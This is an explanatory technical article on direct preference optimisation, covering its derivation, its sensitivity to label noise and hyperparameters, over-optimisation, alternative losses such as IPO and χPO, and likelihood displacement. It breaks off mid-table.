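# How robust is direct preference optimisation to noisy data and hyperparameter choices?

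## What does DPO train a model to do, and what would make it fragile?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, two answers and a label that marks one answer as preferred and the other as rejected. The label may come from a person or, in most popular datasets today, from another language model acting as judge. DPO uses an ordinary classification loss to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It doesn't need reinforcement learning or a separate model to score answers.

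*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which it described as complex and often unstable. It called DPO "stable, performant, and computationally lightweight" and said the method needed no significant hyperparameter tuning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also credits DPO with more stable training. Later experiments have challenged this claim of stability.

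People took some months to adopt DPO. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training models after pretraining, they first had to find suitable data and settings, in particular surprisingly low learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each training step). That delay is some evidence against the idea that tuning hardly matters. DPO then spread widely. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 among the 2025 models that used it, but describes it as a way to get a solid model rather than the best one.

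### The older route: a reward model, then reinforcement learning

Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In the classic recipe the SFT model then writes two answers to each prompt and people pick the better one. A pick is not yet something an algorithm can maximise. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

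$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer has a 50% chance of being preferred to another with the same reward, a 73% chance if its reward is higher by 1, and a 95% chance if its reward is higher by 3. The model therefore allows for disagreement when rewards are close. It also imposes a structure that real preferences need not have. In an example from *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025), if answer A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the model requires A to beat C about 78% of the time.

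RLHF fits a reward model to the labels using this formula. A reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the language model $\pi$ so that its answers earn high reward without straying too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers that the new model generates. β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on, and because a model trained only to maximise reward can collapse onto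 a few high-scoring replies.

### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same penalised objective and solves it on paper. Writing the KL term as an average lets both parts share one expectation, and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is the reference model's distribution, reweighted so that answers with higher reward count for more. Its values do not sum to one, which a normalising term puts right:

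$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $Z(x)$ in place, the expression becomes the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the reweighted distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, which no choice of $\pi$ can change. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible model is therefore

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

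As a recipe this is hopeless, since $Z(x)$ sums over every answer the model could conceivably write. The trick of Rafailov and colleagues was to read the equation in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels, and with it goes the impossible sum. What remains is a formula for the chance of a preference that contains nothing but probabilities from two language models. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and maximising the likelihood of the labels yields the DPO loss:

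$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta h)\big], \qquad h = \Delta_w - \Delta_l, \qquad \Delta = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

An answer's log-ratio $\Delta$ is the change in its log-probability relative to the reference model. The log-ratio gap $h$ is the preferred answer's log-ratio, $\Delta_w$, minus the rejected answer's, $\Delta_l$. The reward margin is this gap multiplied by β, $m = \beta h$.

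β has kept its old meaning, though in a less obvious form. Suppose 73% of labellers prefer one answer to the other. Bradley-Terry then asks for a margin of 1, which takes a gap of 10 at β = 0.1 and a gap of 100 at β = 0.01. A lower β thus sends the model further from its reference. That reasoning assumes the data reveal the 73%. Most datasets hold one label per pair, and on a single pair the loss goes on falling however large the margin grows.

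The equivalence with RLHF is a statement about the exact solution. What happens on the way there depends on the gradient, the direction in which each update pushes the model:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The inner bracket pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The factor σ(−m), which lies between 0 and 1, scales this push. It is close to 0 for a pair that already has a large positive margin and close to 1 for a pair with a large negative one, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that some such weighting is necessary. A baseline that raised one probability and lowered the other without weighting produced summaries that just repeated the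 word "when".

The weight also has a drawback. A pair with a swapped label has the same negative margin as a correctly labelled pair that the model ranks wrongly, so it receives the same heavy weight.

β also stands in front of the whole gradient, so changing it changes the size of every update as well as the balance between fitting the labels and staying close to the reference. Under plain gradient descent, as *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out, lowering β has the side effect of lowering the learning rate. Adaptive optimisers, which rescale each step automatically, often hide part of this. It is one reason to tune the two settings together.

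### One pair in numbers

Take an invented pair in which the SFT model finds the rejected answer much the likelier of the two, perhaps because it is shorter. (An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so long answers tend to have very negative values.) At the start the model and its reference are identical. With β = 0.1:

| | Before training | After some updates |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, preferred answer | −40 | −37 |
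| Log-probability, rejected answer | −30 | −35 |
| Log-ratio gap | 0 | 3 − (−5) = 8 |
| Reward margin | 0 | 0.8 |
| Loss, −log σ(m) | 0.693 | 0.371 |
| Weight, σ(−m) | 0.50 | 0.31 |

The loss has nearly halved, and the weight on this pair's gradient has fallen to about three fifths of its original value. Yet the model still gives the rejected answer about seven times the probability of the preferred one. This can happen because the DPO loss measures change from the reference model, which strongly favoured the rejected answer to begin with.

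If the label in this example had been wrong, the same log-probabilities would give a margin of −0.8, a loss of 1.17 and a weight of 0.69, more than double the weight of the correctly labelled pair. If β were 0.01, the same model would have a margin of 0.08 and a loss of 0.654, so losses at different values of β are not comparable. If the preferred answer's log-probability had dropped to −42 and the rejected answer's to −40, the gap would still be 8 and the loss 0.371, even though both answers had become less likely.

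### Four kinds of fragility

The 2023 evidence for DPO's stability came from three tasks and models of up to 6 billion parameters. Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO's summaries beat human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best, and that DPO held up much better than PPO when they sampled answers more randomly. They had not meaningfully tuned β for this task, though they set it to 0.5 instead of their default of 0.1. This is fair evidence that DPO was easier to run than PPO, but it doesn't show how DPO behaves when conditions get worse. Conditions can worsen in several ways, which need different experiments.

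Fragility to wrong labels is the loss of quality those labels cause. To measure it, researchers swap the labels on a chosen share of pairs, the flip rate ε, and train again with everything else unchanged. They usually measure quality by preference accuracy, also known as reward accuracy, which is the share of test pairs on which the reward margin is positive. Guessing scores 50%. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data fell from 63.3% to 57.0% across five rates of random flips. Even the higher score is only 13.3 points above guessing, which shows how narrow the measure's useful range can be on a noisy dataset.

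A stricter version, ranking accuracy, counts a pair as correct only if the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability outright. The worked pair above passes the looser test but fails this one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) used ranking accuracy to follow nine models through training, separating the pairs whose order changed from the rest. Zhang and Ranganath object to both measures because the test pairs may be answers the trained model would hardly ever write.

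DPO is fragile to settings if its results depend heavily on the learning rate, β and other choices made before a run. Researchers can test this with a grid, training the same model on the same data under many combinations of settings and measuring the gap between the best and worst results. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, ran such grids on five sizes of the Qwen3 model and found gaps large enough for a poor choice to leave a model worse than its SFT starting point.

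Most such comparisons rest on a judged win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge, normally another language model, prefers the model's answer to an opponent's. In the original DPO study, GPT-4 agreed with people on 67% of one set of summary comparisons, and people agreed with each other on 65%. But with a simpler prompt, GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. In the Qwen3 experiments, two judges ranked nine combinations of settings almost identically for models with at least 1.7 billion parameters (rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98), but at 0.6 billion their rankings were weakly negatively correlated (−0.27).

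Benchmarks count right answers on fixed tests of mathematics, science or common sense, so they don't need a judge, but different tests rank the same settings differently. Mahadik and colleagues found average rank correlations between −0.10 and 0.27 among seven such tests, compared with 0.47 to 0.84 among four judged chat evaluations. Some of this variation is natural when tests cover different skills. At 4 billion parameters, the best learning rate for the fixed tests was five times higher than the best for the chat evaluations, so the best settings depend on which kind of evaluation is used.

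DPO could also be fragile to a change of dataset or model, which is different from being sensitive to settings. If only a narrow range of settings worked well, but that range was the same for every model and dataset, one published recipe would work for everyone. Researchers can test for this fragility by choosing settings on one model or dataset and applying them to another. Mahadik and colleagues score the result as regret, from 0 (the transferred settings are the best available for the new model or dataset) to 1 (they are the worst).

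The last kind is fragility to the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the data. Researchers measure it by repeating the run with several seeds and reporting the standard deviation of the score. For plain DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports a mean of 49.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points over five seeds. With that much variation, a two-point improvement would be weak evidence that one method is better than another if each was run only once. However, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which used three seeds, found that DPO generally made results less dependent on the seed.

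Evaluation noise complicates all of this. Lambert reproduces figures from the Olmo 3 project in which re-evaluating the same models gave a standard deviation of 1.24 points on AlpacaEval, a judged chat test, and 0.22 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Part of any apparent seed effect may be evaluation noise. The Qwen3 grids used only one training seed per combination, so some of the difference between the best and worst results there may be luck.

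### Why a low loss is weak evidence of a good model

Zhang and Ranganath give two reasons why the loss, though easy to record, cannot stand in for these measures. First, the pairs are a fixed collection, so an update can improve the order of the two answers in a pair while shifting probability towards a third answer that is worse than either and absent from the data. The loss and the win rate then both fall. Drawing fresh answers from the model throughout training would fix this problem but not the second, which is that the loss scores how well the model's margins predict the labels, whereas a win rate depends on how often the model writes answers that win. Improving one does not guarantee improving the other.

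In the Qwen3 grids, even validation loss predicted final quality poorly, although it is computed on pairs held out of training and so should be a better guide than training loss. Across the five model sizes, its rank correlation with final quality was 0.18 on the chat evaluations and 0.10 on the fixed tests. Picking the settings with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on chat quality, which is worse than the midpoint between the best and worst settings available. At 0.6 billion parameters, the settings with the lowest loss were the worst available, but that result deserves less weight because this was also the size at which the two judges disagreed. Because the loss depends directly on β, Mahadik and colleagues also compared learning rates within each fixed value of β. The correlation between validation loss and overall quality still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67, depending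 on model size.

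## Why can the DPO objective push a model too far?

A model can have a low DPO loss and still be poor, partly because the loss for a pair with a single label reaches its minimum only at an infinite log-ratio gap. The loss also depends only on answers in the dataset, so it doesn't directly limit changes in the probability of any other answer. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the other.

### How one-sided labels remove the limit on the gap

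Suppose many people compare the same two answers, and a share $p$ of them prefer answer A. The average DPO loss on the pair is then

$$-\,p\log\sigma(\beta h) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta h)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma(\beta h) = p$, so at the minimum the model's predicted preference matches the real one. Solving for the gap gives

$$h^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\mathrm{logit}(p)}{\beta}$$

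If 90% of people prefer A, the ideal gap is about 22 at β = 0.1 and about 220 at β = 0.01. A gap of 22 multiplies A's odds against B by roughly 3.5 billion, but across a 200-token answer it averages only 0.11 per token. The problem arises as $p$ approaches 1. If everyone prefers A, the ideal gap is infinite, and increasing β does not make it finite.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) first made this argument in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, released in October 2023, a few months after DPO appeared. They describe a family of objectives that reward a model for some function of the preference probability and subtract a KL penalty. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, DPO and RLHF both correspond to the logit function, which is very steep near 1, so raising the preference probability from 99% to 99.9% counts for about as much as raising it from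 50% to 91%.

Small samples of votes are often unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer A and a dataset records three of their votes, all three will favour A about half the time. With one vote per pair, as in most preference datasets, the recorded share is always 0% or 100%, and β no longer determines where training should end. The push on a pair falls to 0.7% of its maximum at a margin of 5 but never reaches zero, so how far the model goes depends largely on the learning rate and the number of steps. Azar and colleagues mention stopping early as one way to limit the damage.

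This account assumes that the model can fit each pair in isolation. But a language model uses the same weights for every pair, so conflicting labels on similar prompts limit the margins somewhat. A single pass through the data also gives the model little chance to memorise individual pairs.

In theory, RLHF has the same infinite optimum as DPO, because a reward model that fitted unanimous labels perfectly would need infinite differences in reward. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less prone to this problem in practice because engineers regularise the reward model. The regularised model underfits the labels and gives finite scores, which the KL penalty can counteract. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this partly accidental protection.

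They showed the effect with three possible answers and one label for each pair: A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had moved all the probability to A at every value of β they tried. The curves were almost identical across ten seeds. Language models aren't normally trained for 18,000 steps on three comparisons, so the experiment shows where the loss eventually leads rather than where a normal run stops.

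### IPO: a finite target for the gap

The remedy Azar and colleagues propose is identity preference optimisation (IPO). It replaces the logit with the preference probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. In training this becomes a squared loss with a fixed target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

At β = 0.1 the target gap is 5. If labels on the same pair disagree, a share $p$ of them have a target of 5 and the rest have a target of −5. The best compromise is the average of these targets, $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$, which is 4 when $p$ = 0.9.

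| Share preferring A | DPO gap, β = 0.1 | DPO gap, β = 0.01 | IPO gap, β = 0.1 | IPO gap, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 41 | 1 | 10 |
| 90% | 22 | 220 | 4 | 40 |
| 99% | 46 | 460 | 4.9 | 49 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 5 | 50 |

Label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain, also makes the ideal gap finite while keeping DPO's logistic loss.

The tradeoff is that IPO's ideal gap barely changes between 90% and 99% agreement, whereas DPO's ideal margin measures how strongly people prefer one answer. With one label per pair, IPO's target is the same whether the preferred answer is far better or only slightly better. Its squared loss also pulls back a pair that has overshot the target, even if the label is right and the larger gap did no harm. When the model's ranking disagrees with the label, IPO's pull keeps growing with the size of the error, while DPO's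 weight levels off at 1. A mislabelled pair can therefore pull very hard on a model that had ranked it correctly by a wide margin.

IPO still requires a good choice of β. Its target is inversely proportional to β, so setting β ten times too low makes the target ten times too large. Suppose a reference model writes each of two answers half the time, and one is always preferred. The ideal IPO model writes the preferred answer 99% of the time at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10. The ideal DPO model writes it 100% of the time in all three cases, so in this example the choice of β matters only for IPO.

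### Answers that appear in no pair

RLHF's KL penalty averages over the model's own answers, so it rises if the model starts writing things the reference model would hardly ever write. The DPO loss has no such average and depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two stored answers in each pair.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, illustrate the consequence with three possible answers. The reference model writes each of the first two half the time and never writes the third. The dataset holds a single pair, in which the first answer beats the second. If the trained model gives these two answers probabilities $a$ and $b$, the reference terms cancel, the gap is $\log(a/b)$ and the loss is

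$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss reaches its minimum of zero when $b$ is zero, for any positive $a$. A model that always writes the first answer is therefore optimal, but so is one that writes the first answer 10% of the time and the third answer 90% of the time, even though nobody has judged the third answer. RLHF cannot produce this second model because its solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that depends on reward, and the third answer's reference probability is zero.

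One weakness of the example is that the reference model gives the third answer zero probability. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) defines the DPO objective so that it excludes any model that writes answers the reference model never would. A real language model gives almost every answer some tiny probability. But the problem remains if the reference model writes the third answer 0.1% of the time and the other two equally often. The 10/90 model and the model that always writes the first answer then both have a DPO loss of zero. An explicit KL penalty would separate them, because the 10/90 model's KL divergence from the reference model is 6.0, compared with 0.7 for the other.

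RLHF is less prone to this problem, but it can still fail. At β = 0.1, a reward model that wrongly scored the third answer 0.84 above the first would lead to the same nine-to-one split between them.

The problem can also arise when the best gap is finite. Suppose the dataset compares the first two answers twice, with opposite labels. The best gap is now zero, and every model that gives the two answers equal probability is optimal, including one that almost always writes the third. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to show how DPO and related methods can have infinitely many optimal solutions, because any dataset covers only a tiny part of what a model could write. IPO has the same weakness, since Azar and colleagues show in an appendix that its solution is unique only if the data cover every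 answer the reference model can give.

Such solutions exist, but training may not find them, and two small experiments tested whether it does. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight answers, using a dataset that covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one answer that was not in the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model they trained for PPO also overrated some missing answers, but the KL penalty kept this error from carrying over into the model trained with PPO.

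Rafailov and colleagues tested training with even less data. They built a tree of choices that resembles writing a sentence token by token, trained a small recurrent network on three example paths, and then gave it a single preference between two paths. At β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, DPO, IPO and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss, all moved substantial probability to paths that did not appear in the data. Three repeats of the DPO run gave noisy results, as one would expect if many solutions are equally good and chance helps to decide among them.

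### Over-optimisation in language models

Over-optimisation occurs when a model keeps improving on a stand-in measure while its real quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* for reinforcement learning and for best-of-n sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. They used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model instead of people to label the training data for a second, proxy reward model, then tracked the gold score as they optimised against the proxy.

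Rafailov and colleagues tested whether DPO can push a model too far even though it has no proxy reward model to exploit. They used 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, applying DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β each. Each β gave the model a different KL budget, which is how far training allowed it to move from the reference model. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

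As KL divergence increased, the win rate for all three methods rose to a peak and then fell. Similarly, during training, runs with large KL budgets did best after only a quarter of the data, about 180 updates, and then got worse as KL divergence kept rising. One pass over the dataset was often too long, although many practitioners would assume it is too short for overfitting to matter.

At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference than the larger models did, and its quality began to drop almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model achieved higher quality for the same KL divergence. IPO generally ended with a lower KL divergence than DPO at the same β, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no over-optimisation. These IPO results are the study's best support for a finite target. IPO's final KL divergence still depended clearly on β, as its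 formula implies.

The decline followed the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, and $a$ and $b$ as fitted constants, the win rate followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

This curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as this curve. So the data are stronger evidence for a hump than for this particular formula.

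Length accounts for only part of what the models learned to exploit. The implied reward of an answer followed its length much more closely in the smallest model than in the larger ones. But a penalty on length did not fix over-optimisation in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and may have made it worse.

Each win rate in the experiment came from 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 points near 50%, so small differences between neighbouring settings could easily be due to chance. All the runs used one learning rate (0.0000005), and a lower one might have moved the peak. A smaller check with Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, on Anthropic's dialogue data showed the same trade-off, so the hump is not limited to Pythia or to summaries.

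*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) traces over-optimisation to regularisation that uses only stored answers. As the model moves away from the data, those answers become less representative of its behaviour. The paper proposes importance sampling, which gives a stored answer more weight if the current model is more likely to write it. This can correct for changes in how often the model gives the stored answers, but it cannot account for answers missing from the dataset.

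### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues ask whether over-optimisation results from missing information or from poor use of the information available. If the dataset contains no information about an answer, no algorithm can determine whether that answer is good, but an algorithm can avoid answers for which it has little data. In reinforcement learning from fixed data, researchers call this principle pessimism.

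To apply it, one needs a measure of how well the data cover a given model. Huang and colleagues assume that the reference model wrote the answers in the dataset, and define the coverage coefficient of a model π as

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The coefficient $C^{\pi}$ equals 1 for the reference model and grows as π favours answers that the reference model rarely writes. In the modified three-answer example, the model that always writes the first answer has a coefficient of 2. The 10/90 model has a coefficient of 810, about 400 times higher, although its KL divergence is less than nine times higher. If reward estimates have a typical error of 0.1 on the reference model's answers, their average error on π's answers can be as large as $0.1\sqrt{C^{\pi}}$. This is 0.14 for the first model and 2.8 for the second, a much larger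 difference in risk than the KL divergence indicates.

Apart from a constant, the coverage coefficient is the chi-squared divergence between the two models. Huang and colleagues therefore add a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty and repeat the DPO derivation. The result, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), changes one function in the loss. Where DPO uses the logarithm of the ratio $z = \pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, χPO uses

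$$\phi(z) = z + \log z$$

χPO behaves much like DPO when the ratio is small, because the logarithm dominates. At large ratios the new term dominates, so even a modest increase in an answer's probability corresponds to a large reward. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the ideal DPO model can make an answer up to about 22,000 times more likely than it is under the reference model. The limit for χPO is about 11 times, up to a constant factor. χPO also clips the margin inside the loss, so a pair stops contributing to the gradient once its margin exceeds any plausible difference in reward.

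In return Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee. Let $J$ be a model's average true reward, $\hat\pi$ the model that χPO returns and $\pi^*$ any model one would like to match. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and for a suitable β,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V_{\max}\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $|\Pi|$ counts the models that training could return, $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward and $V_{\max}$ bounds the reward differences that any of those models implies. The important term is $C^{\pi^*}$, the coverage coefficient of the good model $\pi^*$, because it means that χPO needs data that cover only that model to compete with it. Comparable results for DPO contain the largest coverage coefficient of any model in $\Pi$, so the guarantee is weak if the data cover even one candidate poorly. *SquareχPO* (2025),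 which extends the method to noisy and private labels, also attributes the difference to DPO's lack of pessimism.

The theorem assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the model class contains the ideal χPO solution. The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ is about 7 when rewards run from 0 to 1 and about 22,000 when they run from 0 to 5, so the bound is more useful for understanding how the error scales than for deciding how many pairs to collect. For preferences that do not follow Bradley-Terry, Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a guarantee based on the coverage of a single model.

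The assumed limit on implied rewards matters because it rules out the 10/90 model. At β = 0.1, DPO's formula implies that the third answer in this model is only 0.84 better than the first. χPO's formula implies a difference of 91 from the same probabilities, which exceeds any sensible $V_{\max}$. But an actual training run might still drift towards this model, because the training loss doesn't include the third answer and clipping affects only pairs in the dataset.

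χPO needs tuning too. The best β depends on how well the data cover the model one hopes to match, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose it from the data. A default value is available, but the error then grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient instead of its square root. They also examine a popular and simpler patch, adding an SFT loss to DPO, and show that it does not earn the same guarantee without an assumption that language models fail to meet.

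### When the model cannot express the reward

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can fail even with unlimited clean data and perfect optimisation. The DPO derivation assumes that the model can represent any distribution of answers. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so it can express only some reward functions. If the true one is not among them, DPO finds the closest one the network can express, and which one is closest depends on how often each pair occurs in the data.

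Their example has three answers with rewards 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It begins at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 1. Suppose every pair in the dataset compares the first answer with the third. People prefer the first, so DPO raises θ, which necessarily makes the second answer, the best one, less likely. At β = 1, θ ends at 1, the best answer's probability falls from 33% to 9% and the average reward drops to 0.85.

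If the pairs compare the first answer with the second instead, θ ends at −0.5 and the average reward rises to 1.20. The people, their preferences and the model are the same in both cases, and only the choice of pairs differs. RLHF with an accurate reward model would improve the average reward whichever pairs the dataset contained.

The conflict is unavoidable in the example because the model has only one parameter. A network with billions of parameters has many more ways to raise the probability of one answer without lowering that of another. The general analysis also assumes a large β, which keeps the model close to its reference, but practitioners often use 0.1 or less. So the example shows that the failure is possible, but not how common it is.

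The proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implied reward of each answer in the dataset during training. A penalty steers these numbers towards changes in reward that would not alter the RLHF solution. They can then absorb the part of the reward that the network cannot express, which would otherwise distort the network. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Accuracy was 25.4% before preference training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. With training pairs made from the exam's own questions, DPO reached 46.6%, IPO 47.2% and AuxDPO 52.0%. The half-point difference between DPO and IPO on the exam-based pairs is too small to mean much. AuxDPO's 12-point lead over DPO on UltraFeedback is harder to attribute to chance, although an extra term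 in the loss could help for reasons unrelated to the theory.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to the reference model instead. If the reference model favours the rejected answer strongly enough, the RLHF-optimal model still favours it. In the worked pair with log-probabilities of −40 and −30, the reference model favours the rejected answer by 10. At β = 0.1, the optimal model reverses that order only if the difference in reward exceeds 1, so more than 73% of people must choose the preferred answer. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF have different objectives whenever the difference in reward is too small to reverse the order. They add a constraint that pushes the model to give the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

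The calculation is right, but the conclusion is open to doubt. Azar and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same best solution whenever the Bradley-Terry fit has finite rewards and the model can represent any distribution, regardless of which answer the reference model favours. On that view, the ranking's resistance to change comes from the KL-penalised objective that both methods share. It also shows a model moving too little. Lowering β would help with such a pair but would make the ideal gaps larger on every other pair.

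A bigger network might fix the failure that Gopalan and colleagues describe, since it can express more reward functions. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish that failure from an error that remains at any network size. DPO gives each answer one implied reward, so the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A must sum to zero. In Zhang and Ranganath's example, 60% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, which requires 78% to prefer A to C. If only 60% did, the sum would be 0.85, and no set of rewards would reproduce all three preferences, even though they are not circular and most people would still prefer A to C. Wills and colleagues average the square of this sum over random triples of answers and use it to bound the loss that remains however large the network is.

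## Why can the preferred answer become less likely during training?

As the earlier worked example showed, the DPO loss can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability falls more. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred answers. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on the phenomenon, so it is hardly rare.

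A model's probabilities must add up to one, so if the two answers in a pair become less likely overall, other answers become more likely. The loss does not include those other answers.

### A three-word example

Suppose a toy model can reply only "No", "Never" or "Yes". Each word has a fixed score, to which the model adds $h$ for "No", $2h$ for "Never" (a stronger denial) and $-h$ for "Yes", where $h$ is a single adjustable number. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model starts at 80% "No", 10% "Never" and 10% "Yes", and is trained on a single preference pair, in which "No" is preferred to "Never".

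DPO can widen the gap only by lowering $h$, which costs "Never" twice as much as "No". It also raises the score of "Yes".

| | Start | $h$ lowered by 1 | $h$ lowered by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (preferred) | 80% | 51% | 13% |
| "Never" (rejected) | 10% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| "Yes" (in no pair) | 10% | 47% | 87% |
| Log-ratio gap | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| DPO loss, β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.644 | 0.598 |

The loss falls at every step, but the model ends up giving the opposite answer. In this example, that happens only because the three words share one parameter. If DPO could adjust each word's score separately, it would raise "No" and lower "Never" by equal amounts, and the same gap of 2 would leave "No" at 94% and "Yes" at 4%.

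### One prompt, one word

Razin and colleagues found much the same behaviour in real models. They used prompts that present a statement and ask whether the model would say it. After SFT on one-word replies, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt for 100 steps at β = 0.1, and repeated this ten times with different prompts. They discarded any run in which the loss ever rose, to avoid mistaking unstable training for displacement.

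| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall in the preferred word's probability | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", variants of "no" |
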